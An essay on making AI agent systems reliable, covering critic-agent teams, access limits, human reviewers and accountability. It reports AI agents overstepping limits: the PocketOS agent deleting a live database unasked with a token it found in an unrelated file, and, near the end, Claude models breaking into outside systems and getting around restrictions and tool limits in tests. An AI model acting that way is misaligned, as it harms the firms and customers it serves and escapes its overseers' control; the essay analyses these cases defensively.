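*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, with more than 50 specialised agents, that customers use to analyse financial data. The researchers work at Isotopes AI, which builds the system. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and writes down in advance what an acceptable result must contain. After the user approves the plan, other agents write code and run it in a separate environment, so the models work from summaries and never handle the raw data.

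Critics then check the code, the charts and the final output. Any critic can veto the work and send it back for another attempt. If the work fails repeatedly, the problem goes to the user. Writers and critics run on models from different companies, although such models still share many errors.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. The figure comes from 522 customer sessions, which ended as follows:

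| Outcome | Sessions | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No critic objected | 130 | 24.9% |
| Resolved after the code critic objected | 337 | 64.6% |
| Resolved after the chart critic objected | 7 | 1.3% |
| Resolved after the output critic objected | 7 | 1.3% |
| User rejected the result | 41 | 7.9% |

The first three rows add up to 474 sessions, or 90.8% of the total, and the output critic brings this to 92.1%. So the "over 90%" is a share of all sessions, including 130 in which the critics found nothing to intercept. Excluding those, the system resolved 351 of 392 sessions, or 89.5%.

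That is close to the advertised figure, but it isn't a catch rate either, because the researchers learned of an error only if a critic objected or the user rejected the result. If the critics and the user all missed a wrong total, the session counted as a success. The calculation also assumes that every objection was justified, which would mean three-quarters of first attempts contained an error.

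Vijayaraghavan and colleagues use a probability calculation to support their account of the critics as successive layers of defence. They multiply the share of sessions with an error by the share of those that got past the code and chart critics, and then by the share that also got past the output critic:

392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522

They observe that the result, about 7.8%, matches the share of sessions in which users rejected the work. But the two figures have to match because the 392s and the 48s cancel, so the calculation would give the same answer whether or not the critics failed independently.

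The false alarm rate is unknown. The researchers argue that unjustified objections correct themselves because later attempts converge on approval, but one of their tests gives some reason to doubt this. When they asked a single model to verify its correct answer to an accounting problem, it switched to a wrong answer in three of five trials. A critic's unjustified veto might likewise lead the writer to replace correct work.

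The reported overhead of 38.6% is the share of total spending that went on retries. In the 392 sessions where a critic objected, customers spent 20,326 credits, including 7,842 on second and later attempts. Retries therefore added 63% to the cost of the first attempts. The 38.6% also excludes the cost of the critics' first reviews. Just 109 difficult sessions, each with at least six extra attempts, accounted for 68% of the spending on retries, so the firm might save money by passing such cases to a person sooner.

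Only one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report to find a $40 discrepancy, allows a comparison with a single agent. A single model succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and expressed high confidence every time. The team succeeded in 18 of 20 but took about four minutes instead of one or two. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance alone would give the team a lead at least this large about 8% of the time. The team also used more computing and handled data differently, so its critic agents may not account for all of the improvement.

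In a detailed example of the same kind of job, the code critic caught missing invoice numbers, dates and totals. This was useful, but a few lines of ordinary software that reject blank fields would have caught all three.

### When extra agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They controlled the comparison by giving each the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked independently and pooled their results at the end. Other teams used a central coordinator, direct messages between agents, or both.

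The results varied widely with the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a centrally coordinated team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent (for example, 54% instead of 30%). On web browsing, agents that exchanged messages directly scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

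A single agent can see the whole history of its work, but a team has to compress that history into messages, and details get lost. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues give the example of two agents that analyse parts of the same accounts, one assuming that the financial year ends in December and the other that it ends in March. Each part may look correct, and the agent that combines them may never learn of the conflict. If the total amount of computing is fixed, each agent in a team also has less of it for its own part.

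Central checking did reduce errors. By the researchers' measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator that validated their work amplified them 4.4-fold. This is good evidence for the third premise, since the coordinator was a model and its checks still helped. But the coordinated teams still amplified errors, so some of the checking only corrected errors that dividing the work had introduced.

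Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this held generally, teams would become less useful as models improved. It may not, because the threshold comes from a statistical model that explains only 37% of the variation in performance, and from fixed-budget experiments on models that developers have since replaced. In the invoice test, the single agent was right 60% of the time, and the team apparently still did better by taking more time. The statistical model is better at choosing a structure than at predicting a score, and it picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations the researchers had held back.

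A team's structure also affects how much harm a faulty agent can do. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who put faulty agents into teams with different structures. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures.

### How teams of agents fail

Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of such failures in 2025, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They developed it from 150 records of agents at work, with the help of expert annotators. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled the full collection of 1,642 records, which came from seven software frameworks. MAST lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) briefly defines. System design failures include agents that depart from their assigned role and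 teams with no rule for when to stop. Misalignment between agents includes cases where one agent ignores another's input. Verification failures are checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong.

Verification failures matter most here because every checker a developer adds can verify incorrectly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a different set of agents and found a rate of 9.1% for incorrect verification and 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input. Verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail.

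Two forecasting examples in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show how checking can go wrong. In one, an agent's correct minority view disappeared after the other agents criticised it, and the team would have done better with less discussion. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

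*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not remove all these failures. According to a summary of the study's early version in *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), clearer roles and better coordination were not enough either. Still, better models seem to help. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* compared three models and found that Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate at the task, also had consistently fewer failures. MAST was not designed to measure how often a single agent would have failed at the same work, so a firm cannot use it to decide whether to use a team.

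MAST also describes agents that share a workspace, whereas agents from different firms may have private information and different loyalties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some MAST failures, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise between such agents, and that others change meaning. For example, MAST counts withholding information as a failure, but a buyer's agent should not tell the seller's agent the highest price the buyer would pay.

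### What agents can borrow from offices

Xian and colleagues argue that a system of agents "cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organization it aims to emulate". They point to differences in incentives and in how steadily agents keep to their roles, and also to the cost of supervision. Monitoring and coordination become more expensive as a firm adds staff, and the same applies to agents. General-purpose agents cost the most to monitor because they can take the widest range of actions. A firm that replaces one general agent with ten therefore has more work to check as well as more agents to check it.

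Debate also does not transfer simply from human teams to AI agents. Organisation researchers distinguish useful conflict within a group from conflict that gets in the way of the work. Xian and colleagues find a similar pattern in research on AI agents, where some argument brings in ideas that a single agent would miss, but too much can lower accuracy or create an echo chamber. More generally, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that teams of agents often fail in the same ways as human teams, and that some failures can be more common among agents.

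Other features of an office are easier to reproduce in software. In the English intensive care units, checks often failed because junior staff could not stop senior doctors. A critic agent with a veto needs no seniority, because the software will not pass the work on without its approval. The veto also avoids the problem in the first forecasting example, because other agents cannot talk the critic out of an objection if the software gives them no chance to reply. Agents also do not get bored after weeks of finding nothing wrong.

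Xian and colleagues also suggest ways to turn the habits of high reliability organisations into settings for coding agents. Developers could imitate a preoccupation with failure by giving the largest reward for a complete program that runs and little or none for each plausible step. They could discourage oversimplification by requiring an agent to execute an operation before committing the change.

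Xian and colleagues do not test these proposals, but they set a sensible standard for doing so. An organisational principle is useful if it performs better on average than a baseline principle over a set of tasks. Waites's system has not met that standard because it had no baseline, and the team of rivals has a baseline for only one task. Kim, Gu and colleagues had a proper baseline, and the same structures that beat it on financial analysis failed to beat it on planning.

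### Barriers that need no judgement

The checkers described so far all have to recognise a mistake, but some barriers limit the harm even if no person or model recognises it. These include least privilege, which restricts an agent's access, automatic tests, and staging environments, which are copies of a system where an agent can work without affecting customers. A delay before deletion allows time to reverse it, and a separate backup survives if the original is lost.

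The safeguards an agent needs depend largely on which irreversible actions it can take. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts agents' actions into 12 classes on this basis. They range from reading and drafting at the safe end to moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents at the other. Judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts bank transfers for a person to approve with one click.

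Hsu and colleagues want software to make dangerous actions unavailable, which is a stronger safeguard than a policy forbidding them. In a team, limits on each agent may not be enough. One agent can retrieve account details, a second can prepare a payment and a third can submit it, though none could do all three alone. A limit in the payment system itself would apply however the agents divided the work.

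How well a barrier limits damage depends on how it is set. Suppose the payment system blocks any transfer above £1,000. An agent that misreads a supplier list could still send 50 wrong payments of £900 each, a loss of £45,000. Replacing that rule with a daily limit of £5,000 would stop the agent after five payments, but would also hold up a legitimate bill for £6,000. Both limits cap the loss without making the agent any better at reading supplier lists, so a firm still needs other checks to find out whether the work is right.

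### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, and rental firms lost access to their reservations (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News).

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem, unasked, by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted the database. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. But these were only instructions, and nothing in the harness blocked a destructive command when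 the agent failed to follow them.

The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software, to delete the volume. It searched the developer's machine and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A sandbox would have limited the agent to the files it needed, but that barrier was missing.

The token gave access to everything in the Railway account, so least privilege was missing too. Railway also offers tokens that work for only one project or environment, but Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway concedes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had not made it obvious which kind to choose. A volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, and the agent then assumed that deleting it would affect only staging. A token limited to staging would have made that mistake harmless.

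To guard against hasty deletion, Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. But this delay did not cover an older route intended for other software. The agent sent its command through that route, which deleted the volume immediately and without confirmation.

The same command affected the backups. Crane said it had deleted all those stored with the volume, while Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable to the customer. Either way, PocketOS could not use them when it needed them. This was a common-cause failure, since one command disabled both the original and the copies meant to replace it.

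The last barrier was the further copies that Railway keeps at another site in case of fires or equipment failures. PocketOS could not restore these without Railway's help. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, but Crane did not announce the recovery until two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Railway's first messages had suggested it could not recover the data.

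A second agent might have prevented this if the software had required its approval before any deletion. But a reviewer that saw only a request to delete a staging volume with a matching name could easily have approved it. A person could have made the same mistake. A token that worked only in staging would have blocked the command whatever the agent or its reviewer believed.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026), and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Other firms' systems still allow similar accidents. In July 2026 the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to a report on a Russian security news site (Antipov, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, 2026). That developer, too, had given the agent unrestricted access, and the backups saved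 only part of the data.

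## People as reviewers of AI work

After an accident like the one at PocketOS, an obvious remedy is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it. How much this helps depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches. Researchers have measured this share in several professions, and it is often lower than the reviewers' confidence would suggest.

### Watching is harder than doing

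Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, explains why people are poor monitors of machines that rarely fail. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who used to run the plant by hand also gradually lose their skill when they only monitor it, yet they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would lack.

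Another irony is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Rarity alone makes errors harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If reviewers of AI work behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an agent's errors as the agent improves, though fewer errors will get through in total (in the experiment, misses fell from 35 to 3 per 1,000 pictures).

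Bainbridge's operators had to watch continuously, whereas someone who reviews a report can choose when to read it. But AI output poses another problem for reviewers because it often looks finished. Typing errors, gaps or a vague paragraph may reveal the weak points in a hurried colleague's report, but a language model can write a wrong paragraph as smoothly as a right one. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an American public defender describes legal AI tools that cite real cases but misstate what the courts decided, an error that only a lawyer who reads the case will notice.

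Invented cases should be much easier to catch, since anyone can look up whether a case exists. Yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. This suggests that many people skip even an easy check, although the miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many fabrications lawyers removed before filing.

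### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Trusting a machine for good reason is different from automation bias, even though it sometimes leads to error. A clerk who is right 80% of the time makes a sensible choice by always accepting the answers of an AI system that is right 99% of the time.

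*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of when less checking makes sense. Checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes, and a missed error takes ten hours to deal with. Full checking therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error (27 ÷ 600). But a reviewer needs to know the error rate to make this choice, and someone who has stopped checking may not find out when it rises.

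To tell automation bias from justified trust, researchers have to look separately at cases where the machine is right and cases where it is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 736 decisions by 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered a question, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where only the system was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases where only they were right. Doctors with extreme automation bias would have switched almost every time in both situations, so these doctors were using some judgement.

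However, the sources could mislead that judgement. When doctors thought no source supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap.

### How many mistakes reviewers catch

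In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where review fails. They gave 36 programmers short tasks and a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that the automatic tests did not catch. They warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

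In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would probably not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 28 of the 43 failures, participants made extra checks that were too general or tested for the wrong problem. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

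People who check an agent's record of its own actions also miss many errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to decide whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They compared a standard display of the agent's steps with a new one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one. The results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the standard display.

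In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They caught 55% of the errors when the rating was four points off and 29% when it was two points off. Reviewers may do even worse when they aren't told what kind of problem to look for. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two of 14 developers noticed security flaws in AI-written code when the task did not mention security.

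These catch rates may not carry over to ordinary work. Participants in experiments have little at stake, and one of the programmers admitted to checking less for that reason, so people might catch more errors in ordinary work. But the researchers planted errors in a large share of the work. A good agent makes far fewer errors, and Wolfe's results suggest that people would catch a smaller share of them.

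### Expertise, explanations and time pressure

Knowledge of the subject helps reviewers catch errors. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partially.

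Knowledge of AI seems to help less. Programmers who often used AI agents caught no more defects than those who rarely did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received ChatGPT recommendations with serious errors planted in three of six cases, and their diagnostic scores were 14 points lower than those of doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, though they were free to ignore it. The trial did not include doctors who hadn't taken the course, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

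Time pressure can make the mistakes caused by AI advice worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to replace a good estimate with a bad one. This happened no more often when they had to hurry, but their final estimates were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

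Explanations are not a dependable remedy, because a persuasive one helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding images that explained the recommendations did not eliminate the loss of accuracy. This fits what happened with the dermatologists' sources.

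### When a person makes the result worse

Adding a reviewer can produce worse work than leaving the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This could happen even if explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, as long as the AI is usually right.

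Reviewers can make good work worse through false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 accounting entries, and a reviewer has the same catch rate and false alarm rate as the experts in *EduPanel*. The reviewer finds 22 of the errors but also flags 95 correct entries. If the reviewer fixes all 22 errors but wrongly changes a quarter of those 95 entries, the accounts end up with about 52 errors instead of 50.

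This danger grows as AI improves relative to the reviewer. An earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises, found that a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task (by 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (by 0.54). That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI.

Review works better when the person and the AI notice different things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs from real software projects. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was added, and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. Its average across the two groups was 71.9%, compared with 82.1% for the people and the AI together. The combined figure depends on how the researchers sorted the bugs, because the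 people automatically score 100% on the first group and zero on the second. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. But human review was still worth having, because people caught the roughly one-fifth of bugs in the first group that the AI missed.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they did not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. For example, a software firm might have an agent search for coding mistakes and a person check whether the program does what the customer wanted.

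### Directing attention to the doubtful cases

A reviewer who can't check everything would benefit most from an agent that could identify which of its own answers are doubtful. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 entries, and a reviewer has time to check the 200 in which the agent has the least confidence, catching 80% of the errors among them. Agent X is more accurate, but its confidence predicts its errors no better than chance. Agent Y makes more errors but has low confidence in most of them.

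| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 entries | 50 | 80 |
| Errors among the 200 entries checked | 10 | 75 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 60 |
| Errors left | 42 | 20 |

Agent Y, though less accurate, leaves fewer than half as many errors as Agent X. If the reviewer had time to check all 1,000 entries and still caught 80% of the errors, Agent X would be the better choice, with 10 errors left instead of 16. Agent Y may also keep the reviewer more alert, since more than one in three of the entries checked contains an error, compared with one in 20 for Agent X. But the five errors that Agent Y makes with high confidence will get through however careful the reviewer is.

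*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) works out mathematically when a less accurate AI would help a person more because its confidence is more informative. In a test of the idea, 110 people watched moving dots and judged which colour was most common. They made better decisions when the AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. The task is very different from office work, but the result makes it more troubling that Rabanser and colleagues found little progress in how well AI confidence does this on one of their two sets of tasks.

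A warning that an AI may be wrong can also come from other models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors ChatGPT recommendations with serious errors in half of the cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the trial cannot show how much of this came from the traffic light. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same ones. A traffic light would be less useful for errors that most models make.

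Reviewers could also use the dermatologists' sources to decide which answers to check most closely. On 38 of 192 questions, most of the doctors who rated the sources found none that supported the system's answer. Those questions accounted for 13 of the system's 24 wrong answers, so a reviewer could find over half of the errors by concentrating on a fifth of the questions. The other 11 wrong answers appeared to have support, and the doctors were most likely to give up a right answer of their own when the system's wrong answer appeared supported.

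### Making people look again

Planting errors for reviewers to find can keep them alert. Airport X-ray machines, for example, occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then tell the screener it was a test. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. But people can also trust a computer too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

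Feedback on planted errors may teach people to check better. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers which of their solutions had failed. In the second half, the programmers fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks revealed the defect. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

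Seeing the agent fail once may make people review its work more carefully only for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Planted errors also let a firm measure its reviewers' catch rate. Suppose a firm plants 50 errors and the reviewer finds 20 of them, along with 10 real ones. The catch rate is 40%, so there were probably about 25 real errors, and the reviewer missed about 15. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The firm must also remove any planted errors that the reviewer misses.

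Another design asks reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The evidence that this prevents automation bias is weak. Chanda's dermatologists answered first, yet they gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Answering first does at least leave a record of disagreements, so a hospital could send every case where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed to another specialist, even if the doctor later adopted the AI's answer. But answering first takes nearly as much work as doing the job without AI, so a firm would probably reserve it for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

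### When approval becomes a formality

Review is weakest when it consists of a prompt that a person has to approve many times a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of such prompts, because people who get used to them stop reading them. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this, for instance by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can start approving by reflex long before a failure reveals the problem.

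Developers can ask for approval less often and make each request more informative. The Singapore document lists several ways to do this, such as having people review a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions and letting people change a proposed action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the output alone does not reliably catch their errors. Most of the experiments described here had people review finished work, so they give little direct evidence for these designs.

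An approval step can work as a barrier if the reviewer has information that does not come from the agent, knows enough to interpret it, and has the time and authority to refuse. At PocketOS, the agent mistook the volume for a staging volume and would have described it that way in an approval request. But a prompt from the hosting company's software showing that customers were using the volume at that moment would have given the reviewer a reason to refuse. A manager can't tell from the approval record alone whether reviewers are reading such prompts, because a reviewer who has approved 500 requests in a row may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading. The manager can find out with little effort by adding a harmless test request that anyone paying attention would refuse.

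## Accountability when the worker is a machine

An approval step also gives an organisation someone to hold responsible when an agent's work goes wrong. Holding human workers accountable can make future work more reliable in three ways. The prospect of punishment gives them a reason to take care, dismissal or the loss of a licence removes those who fail repeatedly, and an inquiry makes people explain what happened so that others can prevent a repeat. Courts can also order someone to compensate the injured. This decides who bears the cost of an error, but it improves reliability only if the prospect of paying leads that person or firm to prevent the next one.

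An AI agent pays no fines, holds no licence and may run as thousands of identical copies. An organisation that uses agents therefore needs other ways to get the benefits of workers who can be fined, hold licences and differ from one another.

### Fines, threats and training

Punishment does not always work well on people either. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but it did not. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% from 2025. By 23 November 2026 it had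 reached 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the last figure will probably rise. These counts imply that about 944 cases date from before 2026. The database held over 200 fewer than that in December 2025, so Charlotin evidently adds many cases late. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline. Sanctions may have helped too, but nobody knows how many lawyers who use AI check its citations because they fear a fine.

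Many of the people who file invented citations represent themselves, so they have no licence to lose through professional discipline. Of the 50 newest decisions in the database in early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The database lists no financial penalty for any of the self-represented people, but it lists penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the lawyers.

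Sanctions can also lead people to fix only what a court is likely to notice. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which opposing lawyers complained about invented quotations in an AI-revised brief. The lawyer responsible filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Requiring checks may work better than threatening sanctions. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) mentions an American state that changed its court rules to require verification in every filing that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate.

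Threatening an AI model does even less. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues offered models tips or threatened them before asking difficult test questions, and found no general effect on accuracy. Those models are now old, but there is no obvious reason why a fine would deter a newer model, since it could not pay.

Training is the closest substitute for punishment. Developers reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour, and the resulting changes apply to every copy of the new version. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes tests in which Anthropic recreated situations where its models had broken into real computer systems. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to between 31% and 33% with newer models. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which change in training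 helped. A model that still does serious harm in almost a third of such situations also needs barriers that work regardless of its training.

Training can create the wrong incentives too. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks may learn to get around obstacles when it should stop, much as a salesperson paid only on commission may learn to mislead customers.

### Dismissal works only if workers differ

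Courts sometimes remove lawyers who misuse AI. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights banned a lawyer whose submission was full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. These rulings protect the courts from careless lawyers, but the software that generated the false citations stays in use. Among the 50 decisions from Charlotin's database, only four entries list a possible AI tool, so a developer or buyer could not use the rest to find out which tools produce the most fake cases.

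Dismissing individual copies of an agent would not reduce errors. Suppose a firm employs 100 clerks, of whom 90 make 10 errors a month each and the other 10 make 90 each, for a total of 1,800. If the firm replaces the worst 10 with typical clerks, the total falls to 1,000. Now suppose 100 copies of one agent do the same work and average 18 errors each. Some copies will make more errors than others in a given month, but only because of chance or harder tasks, so their replacements would also average 18.

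The firm can instead withdraw the version, as regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded worldwide in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Withdrawal is more powerful than dismissal because it removes the fault everywhere at once. But it also stops the version's good work, and the replacement may make new mistakes that nobody yet knows how to catch. A firm is likely to hesitate much longer over this than over dismissing one bad clerk. A narrower remedy is to remove the task or permission that led to the failure and keep using the model for everything else.

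### Logs instead of explanations

The Claude Opus 5 agent that destroyed a live database in July 2026 reported that it was to blame, but an admission of guilt does not explain why it mistook the database for a test one. A model's account of its own reasoning may also be wrong. A log of its instructions, commands and results is better evidence. Engineers can also rerun the same situation many times to see how often the failure recurs, which they cannot do with a person.

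But a log is useful only if someone finds the relevant part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside firm. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious. Using Claude made a review of this size possible, but Claude may have the same blind spots as the models it was checking.

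A later report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

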